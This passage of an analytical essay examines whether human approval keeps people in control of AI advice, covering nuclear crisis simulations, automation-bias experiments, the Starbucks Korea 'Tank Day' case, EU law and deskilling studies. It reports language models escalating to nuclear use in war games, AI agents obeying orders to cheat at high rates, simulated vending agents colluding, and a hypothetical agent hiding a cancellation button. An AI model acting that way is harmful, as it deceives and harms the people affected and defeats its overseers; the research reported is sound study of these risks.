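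Human advisers also frame options, and leaders defer to them too. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American and British intelligence agencies wrongly judged that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. AI could give better advice. Vold, another contributor to the collection, argues that it could help commanders narrow down their options and picture how events might unfold, and could compensate for their tiredness. These benefits are plausible, but her argument doesn't provide trial evidence that commanders make better decisions with AI.

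### Time pressure and deference

AI should in principle give leaders more time. In an invented example, a president has 60 minutes to respond to a possible attack. Her staff need 40 minutes to gather the evidence and draft options, which leaves 20 minutes for discussion. An AI system that did the same work in 5 minutes would leave 55. Even if she then waited 30 minutes for someone to check its assessment against the original reports, she would still have 25 minutes to decide.

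Now suppose the rival state also uses AI and can attack sooner, so she has only 15 minutes. The AI still leaves her 10 minutes for discussion, but nobody can complete the half-hour check, so she has to trust the assessment or ignore it. Even if she knows about automation bias, she may defer to the AI because she has no better information and no time to get any.

Checking matters because most warnings of rare events can be false even when the system is very accurate. Suppose a rival prepares an attack on one day in 10,000, and an AI detects 99% of these preparations but gives a false warning on 1% of ordinary days. Over 10,000 days, it would produce about 100 false warnings and one true one. A leader who heard only that the system was "99% accurate" might treat a warning as near proof that the rival was preparing an attack, when the chance was about 1%. Other evidence could raise that figure,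 but someone would need time to look for it.

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, many of President Kennedy's advisers at first favoured air strikes on the Soviet missiles. He had several days to decide in private and chose a naval blockade instead. Faster analysis would have helped him only if he had still taken those days to think.

### Early war games with language models

Researchers test AI advice about war in simulations because they can't experiment with real wars. The first well-known simulations tested models that are now several generations old. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, run eight invented countries. The countries could negotiate, trade, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons, and another model described the consequences. The researchers scored each action by its severity, with nuclear strikes at the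 top.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* found that all the language models tested escalated at first, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). Peaceful actions were still more common than escalation, and violent or nuclear actions were rare, though they occurred with most of the models.

Also in 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared how language models and national security experts played a game about a crisis between the United States and China. The game had no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices shifted when the researchers changed the scenario, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026).

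### Payne's nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had newer models play opposing leaders of two nuclear-armed states loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games over a total of 329 turns. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. The models saw descriptions of these actions but not the numbers Payne used to rank them.

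Payne reports that 95% of games involved tactical nuclear use, such as a strike on a military target, and 76% reached threats of strategic nuclear strikes. The results for each model follow.

| Model | Tactical use or higher | Strategic threat or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

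The share of games with a simulated nuclear explosion could be lower than 95%. Payne counted every action ranked at or above a limited nuclear strike as tactical use, and two of the higher-ranked actions were threats to destroy cities. A model that threatened a city without firing anything would therefore count as having used a nuclear weapon.

All-out war was rare, and only Gemini chose it deliberately. To represent accidents, the game sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with a more severe one, which turned two of GPT-5.2's choices into all-out war. No model made a concession, even a symbolic one, although eight of the 30 available actions were concessions or withdrawals.

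GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical use in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one, and its win rate rose from 0% to 75%. Opponents had learned to expect restraint from it and were unprepared when it escalated near the end. A government that tested an AI adviser only in exercises without deadlines could also wrongly expect restraint from it under a deadline.

But the deadline games also had different scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of the scenario. One prompt told each leader that the enemy was about to launch a nuclear attack, that hesitation meant "total annihilation" and that success required decisive nuclear action. A model that escalated after reading this was partly doing what the prompt recommended.

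The rules also rewarded escalation. Whichever side took the more severe action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Combat weakened both sides' forces, but territory decided the winner, however many people would have died. The vending machine agents had the same problem, since their score was their bank balance. The high rate of nuclear use is good evidence that these models didn't treat nuclear weapons as forbidden in such a game, but we can't infer from it how often they would advise a real president to use them.

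### Recommending an action to someone else

Advising a leader differs from playing one, because a leader can reject the advice, ask her generals or telephone the other side. Jensen and colleagues' benchmark is closer to advice, since the models recommend a course of action to a state. Two experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis. The researchers varied the country and the wording to produce 9,514 prompts, then gave each prompt to eight models five times and collected about 380,000 answers.

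In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model. Nearly all of these were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of answers, but it also recommended no escalation most often, in 58%. The rates of nuclear threats and use are far below those in Payne's games, which suggests that the situation and the rules strongly affect what models recommend. Even so, 1.9% is high for a recommendation that could kill millions of people.

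The answers were also unstable. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, although the only planned difference between runs was the order of the options. A leader who asked once would get one recommendation with a short reason and no sign that a second attempt might produce a different one. Her staff could ask several times to check for disagreement, but consistent advice could still be wrong because a model can repeat the same mistake.

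Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when North Korea was making the decision. Jensen and colleagues don't treat this as an error, since different countries may have reasons to act differently. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike also made three models choose nuclear options more often. An official could therefore influence the advice by how she describes a crisis, perhaps without meaning to.

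Even the language of a question can change a model's advice. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a test in which a model advises a country at the end of a contest over a scarce resource. The country has armed its nuclear weapons, and its opponent has none and can't retaliate. Only the language differs between versions of the test. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

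Users may be able to reduce these risks. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that simple interventions substantially reduced escalation and variation between answers, and argues that recent studies may have caused too much alarm. Payne's games also included restraint, as when GPT-5.2 played against itself in a dispute over an alliance and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. But an intervention that makes a model cautious in a simulation could fail under a deadline, so developers would have to test it with deadlines too.

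None of these studies shows what happens when a human leader receives the advice. A better experiment would put groups of experienced officials through the same simulated crisis, some with AI advice and some without, and give some of them very little time to decide. As with a company board, researchers could plant errors in the advice to see who followed it blindly. The exercise would still have no real stakes, but it would test the people whose judgement is in question.

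### Promises to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons

Nine states have nuclear weapons, and Jensen and colleagues count seven that have made some kind of promise to keep decisions about using them under human control. The seven are Britain, China, France, India, Pakistan, Russia and the United States, which leaves North Korea and Israel. At a summit in Seoul in September 2024, 61 states backed a non-binding plan that calls for human control over such decisions.

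In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Biden left office two months later, but Erskine and Miller still cited the agreement in January 2026 as part of an international consensus, and Jensen and colleagues listed both countries among the seven that August. Neither reference establishes that President Trump's government has renewed the pledge. The agreement was a political statement rather than a treaty, so it depends on each new leader choosing to honour it. Neither country can inspect the other's command systems to check compliance.

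The promises are still valuable because they rule out a system that launches missiles by itself. Governments also have an interest in keeping them, since few leaders want a machine to start a nuclear war. But most of the promises concern the decision itself and do not limit how much of the information or how many of the options may come from AI.

American policy goes further. In 2024 the Department of Defense promised to keep a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's nuclear decisions, and the Seoul plan uses similar words. "Informing" should cover intelligence and warnings, but an analyst who passes on an AI's summary without checking it would also count as a human in the loop.

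In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more. He could reason this way because he could see what the warning consisted of. If an AI had combined the satellite data with other intelligence and shown him only a high probability of attack, he might not have known that the estimate depended on one faulty source.

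A president may also receive several AI assessments. Erskine and Miller note that the United States has 18 intelligence organisations, which often compete and may each build their own systems. Disagreement between these systems could be a useful warning if they used different models and evidence. But a president with ten minutes to decide might get a single summary that left out the disagreement.

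AI could also give leaders less time to check advice. Leaders can wait if they know that enough of their missiles and submarines would survive an attack. Erskine and Miller warn that better AI surveillance could make those forces easier to find. A president who feared losing them would have a reason to launch sooner, even if humans made every decision on both sides. Promising that humans will decide doesn't remove this pressure, but having forces that can survive an attack would give her time to question the advice.

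### Control in military command

Political leaders and commanders still set the goals. There is no sign in Taylor's case that a chatbot chose a military objective. Seven nuclear-armed states have also promised that people will decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

The cycle of sensing, deciding and acting is most vulnerable when people are working out what is happening. So far, the evidence for failure at this stage comes from simulations and research on deference, not from a documented military decision.

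AI can add capacity by processing more intelligence than any staff could. But capacity also includes time, and Chin and colleagues count having too little time to react as a way of losing control. A state that uses AI to speed up its decisions may be able to process more intelligence but have less time to react.

It is hard to tell whether an AI adviser's goals would match a government's. In Payne's games, the models pursued territory despite terrible consequences, as the rules encouraged, and GPT-5.2 behaved quite differently when it had a deadline. A government could question its adviser about many imaginary crises and still not know how it would respond to a real one.

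## Whether human approval keeps people in charge

Most organisations that use AI rely on a person to approve what it produces, as do states that promise human control of nuclear weapons. This safeguard works only if that person would notice a mistake and could stop it. In May 2026, none of the people who were supposed to approve a Starbucks Korea promotion stopped it, and staff said they had used AI to help write the slogans.

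### The "Tank Day" promotion

Starbucks Korea, which the retail group Shinsegae operates, launched "Tank Day" on 18 May to sell a large steel tumbler called the Tank. The date is the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju uprising, when the military government sent troops, tanks and helicopters against protesters and left hundreds dead or injured, Fortune (2026) reports. One slogan was "Tak on the desk!" "Tak" is an everyday word for a thump, but the phrase recalled the death of Park Jong-chol, a student activist, under police torture in 1987, according to a column in The Korea Times (2026). The authorities had claimed he died after investigators hit a desk with a "tak".

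Shinsegae cancelled the promotion within hours. It dismissed the chief executive, Son Jeong-hyun, and another executive the same day, according to The Korea Herald's *Police raid Starbucks Korea over 'Tank Day' promotion controversy*. Payments at the chain fell by 26.3% in a week.

Shinsegae's auditors spent a week examining 15 people and published their findings on 26 May. Inside Retail's *One week later, the Starbucks Korea boycott is still ongoing* reports that the online sales team settled the name and date on 15 April. The team said it chose the date because online sales were stronger on weekdays, and the Tank because it had the best stock and sales forecast of three tumblers.

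The proposal then went from the team leader to the executive in charge of planning, the head of the strategy division and finally the chief executive. Three people formally approved it and seven others consented, according to Asia Today's *‘탱크데이’ 4단계 보고 지나쳤다… “마케팅 관리 부실” 인정*. None of them objected to holding a Tank Day on 18 May, and some of the seven never opened the attachment with the designs. The company also skipped its legal and social responsibility checks to save time, according to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *텀블러 홍보 문구, AI에 물어 작성”…연매출 3조 스벅의 해명*.

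Approving a draft gives little protection if staff can change it afterwards. The team submitted the proposal on 22 April. A careful manager who opened the attachment then could have caught the name and date, but not the desk slogan, which the team added on 8 May without telling the planning executive or senior management.

All of this is the company's own account, and Shinsegae had an interest in presenting the affair as carelessness. Three of the five team members refused to hand over their phones, and the company kept internal chat messages for only a week. Shinsegae found no clear evidence of intent and left that question to the police, who searched the headquarters in August.

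### How far the AI was to blame

Press accounts disagree about what the AI wrote. Asia Today reports that staff said they thought of the desk slogan themselves, to rhyme with an older slogan for another tumbler, and that the AI suggested a line about holding a third tumbler in one hand. Sing Tao Headline's *南韩星巴克「坦克日」风波︱员工认促销文案「问AI」 审核高层未睇图就批* (2026) attributes the offending line to the AI. Asia Today's version is somewhat more credible because it is more specific, but both depend on statements by employees who were in serious trouble.

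Even if the AI did write the line, it was at most one cause among several. People chose the name and the date, and a request for a rhyme would not have pointed a chatbot to Gwangju unless it included the promotion's start date. There is no sign that the managers knew about the AI's part, so they were deferring to their colleagues rather than to a machine. The case is good evidence that ten people can sign something without anyone checking it, but it is weak evidence about AI.

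Starbucks Korea responded by planning to close its shops at 3 p.m. on 22 June so that staff could watch a training video, and by introducing a checklist for socially sensitive content, according to Seoul Shinmun's *스타벅스 22일 조기 영업종료…정용진·직원 역사교육 받는다* (2026). Edaily (2026) reports that the company later added a content review system and, in October, a unit for digital operations and information security. Starbucks would probably have caught Tank Day if someone had reviewed the final version with a checklist that included anniversaries.

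### A classic experiment on automation bias

People check less when a machine has looked first. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared error rates in a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft and recommended actions. Aviation Today (2000) reported that eighty students took part, half of them with the computer. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the details of what appears to be the same experiment.

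Each student used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a map and several gauges. Over eight trials, 100 events required pressing a button, such as a gauge entering its red zone. The computer announced most of these events to the students who had its help, but it missed six and gave a wrong instruction for six others. The students knew that the computer could be wrong and that the gauges were always right.

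Students with the computer missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while those without it missed 0.18. Students with the computer also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although their gauges or map showed they were wrong. Nearly a quarter followed all six. Excessive trust doesn't seem to explain this, because the students thought the computer was about 82% reliable when it was actually 94%.

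The students with the computer still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 compared with 83.68 for those without it. The published abstract emphasizes that people without the computer outperformed the others, but this was true only on the events where the computer failed. Students with the computer gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 ordinary events and about 6 fewer on the other 12. At those rates, the computer would stop being useful if it failed at about one event in five. But that calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious, and a missed engine fire matters more than a late radio call.

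Adding a second person may not help. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka and colleagues found that pairs were as likely as people working alone to miss unannounced problems and to follow wrong instructions. Holding people accountable isn't a dependable remedy either. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested pilots using airline-style automation and found that imposing accountability made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, though perhaps careful pilots are more likely to feel that way. Alberdi (2009) argues that training and new procedures, the usual responses, don't address all the causes of over-reliance.

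### Studies with language models

Recent experiments suggest that people accept many of the mistakes language models make, even though the models give reasons for their answers, which might make mistakes easier to spot. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers put errors into the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others, even though all 44 had taken a course on using AI that covered checking its output.

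Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people reasoning puzzles with tempting wrong answers and secretly controlled whether an AI assistant was right. Compared with people who had no assistant, accuracy rose by 25 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 15 when it was wrong. Paying people for correct answers and giving them feedback improved their performance, but their accuracy still depended on whether the AI was right.

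Whether people approve a suggestion also depends on how much work it takes to disagree. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck et al., 2025), 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggestions. Those who had to correct any error they flagged were more likely to accept wrong suggestions. An official who can approve a decision with one click, but must write a page to reject it, is in a similar position.

The participants in these studies had little to lose. Newer models also make fewer mistakes than the ones tested, which would reduce the total harm. But a reviewer who sees one error a month has less reason to keep looking than one who sees ten a day, so better AI could make approval a weaker safeguard against the errors that remain.

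### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, examined 41 policies on human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Some restricted decisions made by software alone, some required that officials be free to overrule the software, and others required the human contribution to be meaningful. Green concluded from the research that people mostly can't recognise and correct bad recommendations, although all the policies assumed they could.

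If he is right, an oversight rule can be worse than having no rule. An agency that might have rejected an unreliable system can adopt it on the grounds that a human will check every case. When the system harms someone, managers and suppliers can blame the official who approved the decision, even though that official had no realistic chance of catching the error. Australia's Robodebt scheme supports part of this argument, since adding a manual step in 2017 did not stop the unlawful debts.

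Green proposed shifting the burden of proof to agencies. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the justification and evidence.

Other researchers reply that people can oversee algorithms well in the right conditions. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault had made the software show some wrong risk scores. Staff had not been told about the fault, but they were more likely to depart from the software's recommendation when the score was wrong. They also had other information, including what the caller had said. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), Sterz and colleagues say an overseer needs the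 power to affect the outcome, access to the relevant facts, control over their own actions, and intentions that fit the role.

The reply shows that Green's pessimism doesn't apply everywhere, but it also supports his proposal. Hotline staff could catch errors because they had information that the software lacked. An official who sees only a score and a button can't do the same, and writing "meaningful oversight" into a policy won't give her the missing information. It seems reasonable to ask the agency to prove that its reviewers catch errors before anyone relies on their review.

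### Dice, cheating and the way people instruct a machine

Approval also assumes that the person approving wants the work done honestly. The 13 experiments in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether delegating to a machine makes people more willing to cheat. They had more than 8,000 participants in total, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*.

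In the basic task, participants watched ten die rolls on a screen and reported the numbers. They earned one cent for a reported 1, two cents for a 2, and so on. The rolls added up to 35, so an honest report paid 35 cents, while reporting ten sixes paid 60.

One group reported the rolls themselves. The others left the reporting to a simple program, which they instructed in one of three ways. Some wrote rules stating which number to report for each roll. Some chose whether to train the program on examples of honest reports, occasional cheating or a six every time. The rest set a seven-position dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

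| How participants reported | Approximate share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Did it themselves | 95% |
| Gave the machine explicit rules | 75% |
| Chose examples to train the machine | 50% |
| Set a goal on the dial | 15% |

The first study had 597 participants, and those assigned to a machine had to use it. The second had 801, who could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty rates were almost the same as in the first study. The researchers had not expected the drop in honesty among people who wrote explicit rules.

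The lowest figure may exaggerate the gap, because only one of the seven dial positions counted as honest. A person who moved the dial one notch towards profit counted as a partial cheat. The main results still held when the researchers measured how much the reported numbers rose. Between a third and a half of those who cheated with the dial turned it all the way to profit.

### Who obeys a dishonest order

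Köbis and colleagues then had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language for both a human agent and a language model. Another 975 people acted as the human agents and could earn a bonus for following the instructions. The people who wrote the instructions described about a quarter of them as asking for some cheating. The dice task gave no clear evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked other people.

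The AI agents, however, obeyed orders to cheat more often than the human agents did. When told to cheat as much as possible in the dice task, 42% of human agents complied, compared with 93% for GPT-4, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development reports. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each obeyed 98% of such orders in that task, and Llama 3.3 obeyed 79%. In a second task, people earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, which was taxed at 35%, with the tax going to the Red Cross. Human agents obeyed 26% of the orders to cheat fully, and GPT-4 obeyed 61%.

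Adding a general reminder about honesty did little to stop the newer models from cheating. The most effective measure was an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of the user's instructions. A company could ban other kinds of cheating the same way, but it would have to anticipate each one. Someone who wants the machine to cheat also has no reason to add the ban.

The stakes were a few cents, and developers have since replaced all four models, so a current model may not obey 93% of dishonest orders in an office. But the experiment supports the argument about officials who can say no, because most people in these tests refused to cheat fully. If a dishonest order goes to a machine that obeys, the person who wanted to cheat may be the only human involved.

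### Why "maximise profit" is a convenient instruction

Most people want to see themselves as honest and to be seen that way. Writing "if the die shows 1, report 6" makes that difficult. Turning a dial towards profit leads to much the same result without the person having to describe the cheating. Köbis and colleagues argue that this makes cheating feel less wrong, and they expected people to cheat more when they could plausibly deny that they meant to.

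Suppose a sales director wants fewer customers to cancel their subscriptions. If she wants an employee to hide the cancellation button, she has to ask him explicitly, and he may refuse or keep the email. She could instead tell an AI agent to reduce cancellations by 10%. The agent moves the button to a page few customers find, cancellations fall, and she approves the monthly figures. She has approved the result without approving the method, and can truthfully say she asked for nothing improper.

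She may not have wanted anything improper either. A vague goal helps a dishonest leader, but it also lets an honest one avoid finding out how the goal is met. Köbis and colleagues mention a rental pricing algorithm that was marketed as seizing every opportunity to raise prices and engaged in unlawful price-fixing. The agents in the simulated vending business also colluded after being told to maximise their profits.

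A board can make this harder by requiring whoever sets an AI's goal to state which methods are off limits, and by having someone examine how the AI reached the target. The director would then have to decide whether a hidden button was acceptable before the agent tried it. Broad goals are still useful because nobody can foresee every good method, but a leader who leaves the method open should have to review what the AI did.

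### When European law treats a score as a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, a law authorises or the person has explicitly agreed to. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

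The word "solely" seems to let a company avoid the rule by having an employee sign each decision. European data protection authorities have partly closed this loophole. Their guidance says that a token gesture is not enough and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

The Court of Justice of the European Union decided a harder case in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave a bank a score estimating how likely a woman was to repay a loan, and the bank refused to lend to her. When she asked SCHUFA about the score, it disclosed only the broad outline of its method and argued that the bank had made the decision.

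The court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led the bank to refuse almost every consumer loan application. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, the woman could have been left without an explanation from either company, since the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA claimed it had made no decision.

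The court considered what people do with a score as well as who signs. That is the right approach to AI advice in general, although the court left open how strongly someone must rely on a score before it counts as a decision. The rule protects individuals from decisions about them, so it would not cover a board that follows an AI's strategy or the choice of a slogan for a tumbler.

### What the AI Act requires, and when

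Article 14 of the AI Act covers high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, credit and welfare. Providers must design each system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse a result, and stop it. Article 26 requires organisations using such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

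When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, at least two people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Separate confirmation matters because the pairs in the flight experiment did no better than individuals. Two reviewers who form their own views before comparing them should catch more errors than two who look at the same recommendation together.

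These duties were due to apply to most high-risk uses from August 2026. The National Law Review (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, reports that an amending law postponed high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as machinery.

The Act therefore only partly addresses Green's objection. It requires competent overseers with real authority, which many of the policies he studied did not. But neither article sets a minimum time for a check or requires an organisation to test whether its overseers catch errors. A company could formally comply even if its staff approve everything.

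### What a real approval needs

A reviewer first needs enough time to check each recommendation. An official who had to approve 120 AI recommendations in an eight-hour day would have four minutes for each. If a proper check took 15 minutes, she could do 32 and would have to approve the other 88 on trust. Her employer could hire more reviewers or have her check a random sample thoroughly, but it shouldn't claim that a human reviews every case unless one does. Some decisions, as in a military crisis, also have fixed deadlines that extra staff can't extend.

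She also needs knowledge that doesn't come from the AI. The flight students had accurate gauges, and the hotline staff had the call itself. At Starbucks Korea, some of the signatories surely knew what 18 May means but didn't apply that knowledge to the promotion. Someone should have asked them directly whether the name was suitable for that date. Reviewers must also stay in practice, since people can lose the skill to check work they no longer do.

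An official has the authority to refuse if the work stops when she says no and refusing doesn't damage her career. Colleen Taylor, the Australian compliance officer, knew enough to recognise that the debts were wrong but could only write to her superiors. A refusal should also take no more effort than an approval. An employer that requires three signatures to reject a recommendation and none to accept it shows the official that it prefers approval.

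Finally, the organisation needs a record of refusals, including the reasons and what happened next. If a reviewer never refuses anything, the organisation can plant errors to check whether she is reading the recommendations, and it could test a company board the same way. Airports already test security staff like this, by inserting images of fake weapons into the X-rays they examine. Suppose an agency plants 20 errors among the official's cases, and she stops 8, or 40%. If she also stopped 10 genuine errors in that period, there were probably about 25, and 15 got through. Managers would learn more from this estimate than from her signature, even though it is rough and assumes that the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones.

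### Control at Starbucks Korea

Shinsegae kept the ability to set and change goals. It cancelled the promotion within hours, although the damage to its reputation was done.

The cycle of sensing, deciding and acting failed before the launch. People could see the name and date for a month but didn't connect them to Gwangju, and management gave its approval too early to cover the slogan. Chin and colleagues list mistimed intervention as one way this cycle can fail.

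The company could have caught the mistake, since it had a legal team and a social responsibility team, but it chose not to use them.

It is less clear whether the staff's goals matched the group's. If their account is true, they wanted a rhyme and good sales, which suited the company well enough, and the problem was that nobody checked the result. If the police find that someone intended the insult, the failure was much more serious, and the AI had even less to do with it.

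## Taking work and judgement back from AI

Shinsegae could cancel the Tank Day promotion within hours because nothing had to replace it. But to take a whole job back from AI, an organisation has to notice that the AI is doing it badly and then find people who can do it instead. The delegation is reversible only if the organisation can do both at a cost it can bear.

### Klarna's customer-service assistant

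Klarna, a Swedish buy-now-pay-later company, introduced a customer-service AI assistant built on OpenAI's technology in early 2024. After a month, it announced that the assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations, or two-thirds of its customer-service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents (FF News, *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*). Klarna also said that customers now solved their problems in under 2 minutes instead of 11, made 25% fewer repeat inquiries, and were as satisfied as they were with human agents. Fortune (2024) reported that this success seemed to have changed how Klarna hired, with poor prospects for anyone who wasn't an engineer.

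These were Klarna's own figures. OpenAI published them too, but it had supplied the technology and was not an independent source. At 11 minutes each, 2.3 million conversations come to about 420,000 hours, or 600 hours a month for each of 700 agents, whereas a full-time agent works perhaps 160 hours a month. Either human agents handled nearly four chats at once, or the 11 minutes included time that customers spent waiting. The fall in repeat inquiries is also ambiguous, because customers stop asking both when their problem is solved and when they give up.

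Customer service is one of the easier jobs to take back from AI. If an assistant gives bad answers, customers complain within days. The company can compare the assistant's chats with those of human agents in the same week, and it can hire new agents and train them fairly quickly.

Taking work back is also easier when a company has handed over only part of it. The third of Klarna's chats that its AI assistant didn't handle, about 1.15 million a month, presumably stayed with people, who could train newcomers. But to take everything back, they would have had to triple their workload and replace an assistant that worked around the clock in more than 35 languages. For a company in that position, taking back only the difficult conversations would be much cheaper.

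### Complaints, measurement and hiring outside a call centre

A shopper who gets a bad answer knows it and can shop elsewhere, but people harmed by a bad strategy may not know they were harmed. Customers don't complain about a product that a company never developed, for example. Citizens do complain about public policy, but complaints help only if the people who receive them have a reason to act. The Australian and Dutch governments kept their welfare debt policies for years despite complaints.

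Strategy is also harder to measure. Klarna could run human and AI agents side by side, but a country has one energy policy at a time, and no one can see how a different policy would have turned out.

Hiring may be the hardest condition to meet. Many people can learn to answer questions about refunds, but few know why a ministry wrote its pension rules as it did, or which alternatives it tried and dropped. A ministry could bring back retired officials for a while. But if every ministry and company had delegated the same work to AI for 20 years, hardly anyone who knew how to do it would be left to hire. This is one reason a whole society might be unable to take the work back.

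Some government work does resemble customer service. A council that lets AI process parking permits could find the AI's mistakes and take the job back about as easily as a company could.

### Doctors before and after AI

People who hand a task over to AI may lose the skill to do it, even if they stay in their posts. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics. The doctors used a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. From late 2021, an AI system marked suspicious growths on the screen on some days but not others. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without it in the three months after.

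The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before, and in 22.4% of 648 patients after. Detection of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

AI may not have caused the drop. The study wasn't randomised, and the clinics carried out almost twice as many examinations in the second period, because Poland had suspended its screening programme, which let them take more people from the waiting list. The doctors may have had different kinds of patients or less time for each. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against blaming AI alone. Sánchez's review of AI in medical diagnosis, *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), treats the result as an early signal that needs further testing.

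A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. The six experienced doctors found one in 28.3% of examinations before using AI and 27.2% after they stopped. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while using AI. Their rate was 36.3% afterwards, but the gain over their starting rate almost disappeared once the researchers adjusted for which doctor did each examination.

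Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once doctors stop using AI. That would help anyone hoping to take work back from AI. But a moderate loss is still possible, because the trial's margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23%. All these doctors also kept examining patients throughout, whereas a manager who lets AI make a decision may stop making it altogether.

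### Fifteen minutes with an assistant

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in the United States. Some participants worked through fraction problems or reading questions with GPT-5 in a sidebar, and others worked without it. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems.

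| Experiment | Solved by people who had used AI | Solved by people who had not |
|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 57% | 74% |
| Fractions, second version | 71% | 77% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% |

The gap measured in the first version is probably too large. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, but people who were bad at fractions could reach 3 by copying the AI's answers. In the second version, everyone took a short test before anyone had the AI, and the gap shrank to 6 percentage points.

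The AI users had missed some practice, and some also stopped trying, but a quarter of an hour is too short for anyone to forget fractions. In the reading experiment, the AI users skipped 8% of the final questions, compared with 1% for the others. The difference in skipping was smaller in the second fractions experiment and could be due to chance. Payment didn't depend on correct answers, so people lost nothing by skipping, whereas a professional would have more reason to persist. The researchers also tested everyone immediately, so the effect might have worn off by the next day.

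How people used the assistant may matter more than whether they had it. In the second fractions experiment, the 61% of the AI group who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as people who never had the assistant. The groups had similar scores on the first test, but people chose how to use the AI, and those who asked for answers may have been less interested in the task. If the way people used the AI caused the difference, a director who drafts a plan and asks AI to criticise it will keep more of her skill than one who asks AI for the plan.

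### Handing over judgement

Losing a skill doesn't always matter. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) give the example of people who can't navigate by the stars but have GPS. They worry more about people who come to believe false things, stop judging by their own values, or act against those values.

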